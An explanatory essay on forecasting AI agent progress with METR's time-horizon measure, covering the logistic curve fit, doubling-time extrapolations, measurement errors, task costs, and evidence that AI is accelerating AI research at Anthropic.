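Employment figures reflect agents that developers have since replaced with better ones, so forecasters need another measure to predict what agents will do in a year or two. They mostly use METR's time horizon, which measures an agent's ability by how long the tasks it can complete take a person. Time horizons have grown at a fairly steady rate for years, so forecasters can extrapolate the trend to predict when agents will complete tasks that take a person a month or a year.

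### How METR calculates a time horizon

For each task, METR needs to know how long a human takes, which it gets from timed contractors or an estimate, and how often an agent succeeds. In a note on its statistical model, METR (2026) describes about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. An agent typically attempts each task eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. Tasks in large families get less weight so that, for example, a long series of crossword puzzles can't dominate the result.

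An agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits this fall with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for outcomes that can go only two ways, using the logarithm of the human time. In its simplest form, the curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time. METR chooses *h* and *k* to fit each agent's results. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The value of *k* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 2^*k*, whether the task grows from one hour to two or from 20 hours to 40.

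The 80% time horizon is the human time at which the agent succeeds four times out of five. The odds there are 4 to 1, so it equals *h*/4^(1/*k*). Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *k* of about 0.86. With that value, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has these chances:

| Human time of the task | Chance of success |
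|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% |
| 8 hours | 80% |
| 40 hours | 50% |
| 80 hours | 36% |
| 200 hours | 20% |
| 680 hours | 8% |

Epoch AI estimates that a person would need 80 to 680 hours to rebuild gotree. With the same *k*, Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours, would have had a 3% to 16% chance on a typical task of that length. Yet it rebuilt gotree, according to Epoch AI's preliminary results from April. The likely explanation, from Cotra, is that agents already seem to have horizons of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks. METR's tasks are less precisely specified. An agent can therefore have very different time horizons on different kinds of work.

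The 80% horizon is the less reliable of the two figures. METR points out that a curve with only two adjustable numbers can't fit an agent's results on short and long tasks separately. When an agent starts to solve a few very long tasks while its results on short ones stay the same, the fitted curve becomes flatter. For example, if *h* rises from 40 to 50 hours and *k* falls from 0.86 to 0.7, the 80% horizon drops from 8 hours to just under 7, although the agent has not become worse at anything.

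A reanalysis called *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are also about ten times too long. Some eight-hour tasks are much harder for an agent than others, but METR's curve treats tasks that take people equally long as about equally hard. The hardest tasks shorten the 80% horizon by more than the easiest ones lengthen it. If this is right, an agent with a reported 80% horizon of eight hours might succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take people less than an hour.

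### From horizons to dates

To find the trend, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates, with the horizons on a logarithmic scale, and fits a straight line. On this scale, a straight line means that the horizon always takes the same time, *d*, to double. Growing from a horizon of *h*₀ to a longer one, *H*, then takes

time = *d* × log₂(*H*/*h*₀)

Across 13 models released from 2019 to 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. A working month, which they counted as 167 hours, is 200 times as long, or 7.6 doublings away. At seven months each, those doublings would take about four and a half years from the model's release in February 2025, so the horizon would reach one month in the second half of 2029. Their own range for a one-month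 horizon was late 2028 to early 2031.

Growth has since been faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 revision, put it at about tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold. The post forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) took up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. A company can increase a small budget tenfold much more easily than a large one.

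METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, did not show that slowdown. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a press account that cites The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Their horizons double roughly every 3.6 months, or again about tenfold a year. The table shows how long agents would take to get from a 40-hour horizon to longer ones at this rate and at the old one.

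| 50% time horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 7 months | 14 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 20 months | 40 months |

At the faster rate, agents in the summer of 2028 would have a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled professional a year, if the tasks resemble those in METR's collection.

A single model's horizon can be very uncertain. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the two ends of that interval are 13 months of progress apart. Too few of the tasks were hard enough for the model. Only 19 software tasks were longer than eight hours, and it solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The November update added much longer tasks, which should reduce the uncertainty if the human completion times are accurate.

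#### Cotra's forecast for 2026

A prediction that Cotra made on January 14, 2026 shows how hard it is to forecast even one year ahead. The leading model on METR's tasks was then Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because of signs of faster growth, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

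Opus 4.6 came out in February and had a horizon of about 12 hours. On March 5, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. The November figure of about 40 hours is at the top of the January range and well below the March guess, though METR changed its tasks before November. With hindsight, the January forecast relied too heavily on the slow growth before 2024, and the March one probably relied too heavily on a single model. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows from five hours to 40 in 11 months.

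#### Why the line may bend

Several kinds of growth can fit the same data. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Agents would then reach a 2,000-hour horizon in 16 months, instead of the 20 they would need if the doubling time stayed constant. If each doubling took 10% longer, they would need almost 26 months. After two doublings, the three paths are still less than a month apart, so seven months of new results would hardly show which path agents were following. The difference matters greatly later, because if each doubling kept taking 10% less time, an unlimited number of them would fit into three years.

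The scale may also distort the trend, because METR assumes that difficulty for an agent rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian dropped this assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises almost evenly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the growth while models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range took little improvement in ability. Current models are well beyond that range, so this effect can't explain their recent progress.

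The task-length scale may stop working for very long tasks. Cotra argues that people can rarely divide a one-hour task, such as fixing one failing test, because each step depends on the last. A project that takes one person a month is easier to split, and nearly every project that takes years is made up of smaller pieces. If some agents could reliably do 80-hour pieces while others divided up the work and kept good records, they might make progress on projects of any size. The horizon would then jump from weeks to years.

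Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring tasks by the calendar time a large team would need instead of the time one person would need. A project that a team could finish in a week would then count as a one-week task, even if it would take one person a year.

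### What errors in human times do to a forecast

If METR's human times were all too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the growth rate across models would stay the same. Correcting the error would move the forecast date for any milestone later by *d* × log₂ of the factor, where *d* is the doubling time.

| All human times wrong by a factor of | Shift at a 3.6-month doubling | Shift at a 7-month doubling |
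|---|---|---|
| 2.3 (the typical spread between people) | 4 months | 8 months |
| 8.5 (the two ends of the gotree range) | 11 months | 22 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 23 months |

An error that makes a cost ratio almost useless can therefore be tolerable in a forecast, and it matters less the faster agents improve. In the reanalysis that considers METR's 80% horizons ten times too long, for example, the error changes timelines by at most about a year.

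ErnestScribbler also tested how much errors in the human times could change the doubling time. The reanalysis allowed for failed attempts, averages based on only a few people, and tasks with estimated times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%. A 10% change in the doubling time would move the forecast date for a 2,000-hour horizon by about two months.

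An error that grows with task length matters more because it changes the slope of the line. Suppose METR's times are right for one-hour tasks but increasingly too long for longer ones, so that a task listed at 40 hours takes a person 17.4 hours, or 2.3 times less. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the measured horizon would grow from one hour to 40 in 5.3 doublings, or 19 months. The true horizon would grow only to 17.4 hours in that time, which is 4.1 doublings, so its doubling time would be 4.65 months.

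Agents would then need about 32 months to reach a true horizon of 2,000 hours, instead of the 20 in the original forecast. If all the times were wrong by the same factor of 2.3, agents would need about 25 months. The gap between the two cases grows as the target gets longer.

Some evidence suggests that such errors occur. Kwa and colleagues found an even shorter doubling time when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, possibly because its annotators had underestimated the length of easy tasks the most. This would widen the range of estimated task lengths and make progress look faster than it was.

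The error could also make the chart understate how fast agents are improving. This would happen if stronger contractors took METR's harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler could not check whether they did. The finding that doubling times are robust therefore doesn't cover this case, which is the most worrying one. It matters more as tasks get longer, because most of the longest tasks have only estimated times.

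### What the longest tasks cost

METR's chart doesn't show the cost of running an agent on each task. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that as agents complete longer tasks, the cost of the longest ones may be rising as well. If so, part of the trend comes from larger budgets, and agents might be able to do a month's work before they can do it more cheaply than a person.

The way agents use tokens makes this plausible. In the earlier example at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, twice as many steps cost 2.75 times as much, while a person's pay only doubles when a task takes twice as long. Suppose an agent's attempt at a five-hour task costs 5% of a person's pay for the same task. If costs kept growing at these rates, an attempt would cost 13% at 40 hours and 37% at 400 hours. An agent at its 50% horizon needs about two attempts per success, which would raise these figures to 26% and 75%. Scaffolds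 that condense the history would slow the increase.

The agent costs observed so far could rise a lot before they matched the cost of human labor. More than 80% of the successful runs that Kwa and colleagues studied cost less than a tenth of what a person would be paid for the same task, and the gotree run cost between 0.4% and 3% of the assumed cost of an engineer. However, the first figure comes mostly from short tasks, and the second comes from a single run on an exactly specified task. Falling prices also don't rule out much higher costs on longer tasks. Prices have fallen most steeply for models of a fixed ability, while the longest tasks need the newest model, and Zhu found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling.

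The best-known milestone in this kind of forecasting, the "superhuman coder", includes requirements for both cost and speed. It comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025. The milestone requires that an AI company can run 30 times as many copies of the agent as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. On average, each copy must also complete the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

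A company with 500 research engineers would need 15,000 copies. At the gotree run's $18 an hour, running them without a break would cost about $2.4 billion a year at list price, though an AI company would pay only its own costs. The speed is harder to judge. In working hours, the 14-hour gotree run was 6 to 49 times as fast as Epoch AI's estimate for a human engineer, a range that includes the required 30. But if the best engineer were twice as fast as the one Epoch AI had in mind, the range would be 3 to 24. The definition also covers all the coding in AI research, most of which has no reference program to copy. A superhuman coder therefore needs other abilities besides a long time horizon.

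### Whether AI research is about to automate itself

Some forecasters think that AI has already begun to speed up its own development. If so, even a 3.6-month doubling time could shorten. Their main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. As summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the assessment's central finding is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (confidence interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase.

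METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Benjamin Todd, another forecaster Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation by the end of that year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Progress comes partly from training models with more computing power and partly from better methods that get more ability out of the same computing power. If the two had contributed equally before and only the methods sped up, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total pace. Cotra uses a range of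 two to three times.

Better methods in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally:

pace of new methods = labour^½ × computing power^½

If computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, finding methods at two to three times the previous rate takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises the figure to about 10 because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. In a simple extrapolation where each gain speeds up the next, Cotra projects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year.

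The calculation depends heavily on the assumed exponents. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the same pace would require only 2.7 to 4.8 times as much labour before the adjustment for harder ideas. With an exponent of 0.3, it would require 10 to 39 times as much. Even a factor of 2.7 would be a large effect. The calculation's agreement with the staff's reports is weak support for it, because developers in METR's 2025 trial greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

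The evidence for the doubling itself is hard for outsiders to check. The main published measure is an internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines benchmark scores. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Mowshowitz notes that the scores of public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Anthropic released Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. A single jump would bring every milestone forward by the same number of months, while a faster rate would bring later milestones forward by more. The scores of unreleased models fit a faster rate better, and Mowshowitz considers them decisive. They strengthen the case for a faster rate, but the choice between the two explanations depends on a few recent models.

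Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI-driven progress of twice the earlier pace, whether observed or expected. Based on the assessment, Cotra judged that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expects from future models, not what it has observed in current ones.

### Whether checkable tasks predict the rest of the work

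METR's new tasks include some that a program can't score. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers judged. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning is easiest to use when a computer can check the answer, which helps explain why agents have improved faster at coding than at choosing a research direction.

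Agents are improving at these tasks too. METR calls Claude Opus 5.5's evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A design can apparently meet that standard even if METR's staff wouldn't use it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish. Ratings like these can't be converted into a doubling time, because nobody knows how far "clearly below" is from "borderline above".

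Kwa and colleagues had looked for a similar difference in 2025. They rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Among tasks of similar length, agents did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at about the same rate on the messier half as on the tidier half. This suggests that messiness delays automation by a fixed period without slowing the trend. The evidence for this is limited because even the messiest tasks were scored automatically.

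In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) criticizes capability forecasts by comparing them with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside the companies. Naam converts benchmark scores into METR-style horizons and gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models on September 1. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam uses the same models for the benchmark and internal figures, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

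The figure of 26.7 hours looks too high. If the 2025 ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons still holds, the 50% horizon of 40 hours in METR's update would mean an 80% horizon of about 8 hours, which is 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Much of the remaining gap may come from differences in measurement. METR times newcomers to the code, who can take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's figure uses the time its own engineers would need, this difference alone could explain a large part of the factor of 40.

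Some real tasks may also be impossible for anyone, an objection that Naam discusses in an addendum. If 15% of a company's tasks are impossible, an agent needs to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the curve for an agent with a 40-hour horizon, the chance of success is 80% for 8-hour tasks and 94% for 1.6-hour tasks, so the impossible tasks would shorten the agent's 80% horizon from 8 hours to 1.6.

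These corrections are more useful for METR's chart than for an employer, who has to deal with messy tasks whether or not they make a fair test. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original collection.

For a forecast, the growth of these internal horizons matters more than their present length. If they were 40 times shorter than METR's but doubled just as fast, real work would lag the benchmark by about 19 months. Naam argues that they also grow much more slowly, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far less between June and October than the forecasts implied. That would be a serious problem for the forecasts, but four months is only enough time for about one doubling, and a change in the mix of tasks could hide a single doubling. A longer record would be much clearer, because at METR's rate OpenAI's horizon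 would grow from 12 minutes to about two hours by the autumn of 2027.
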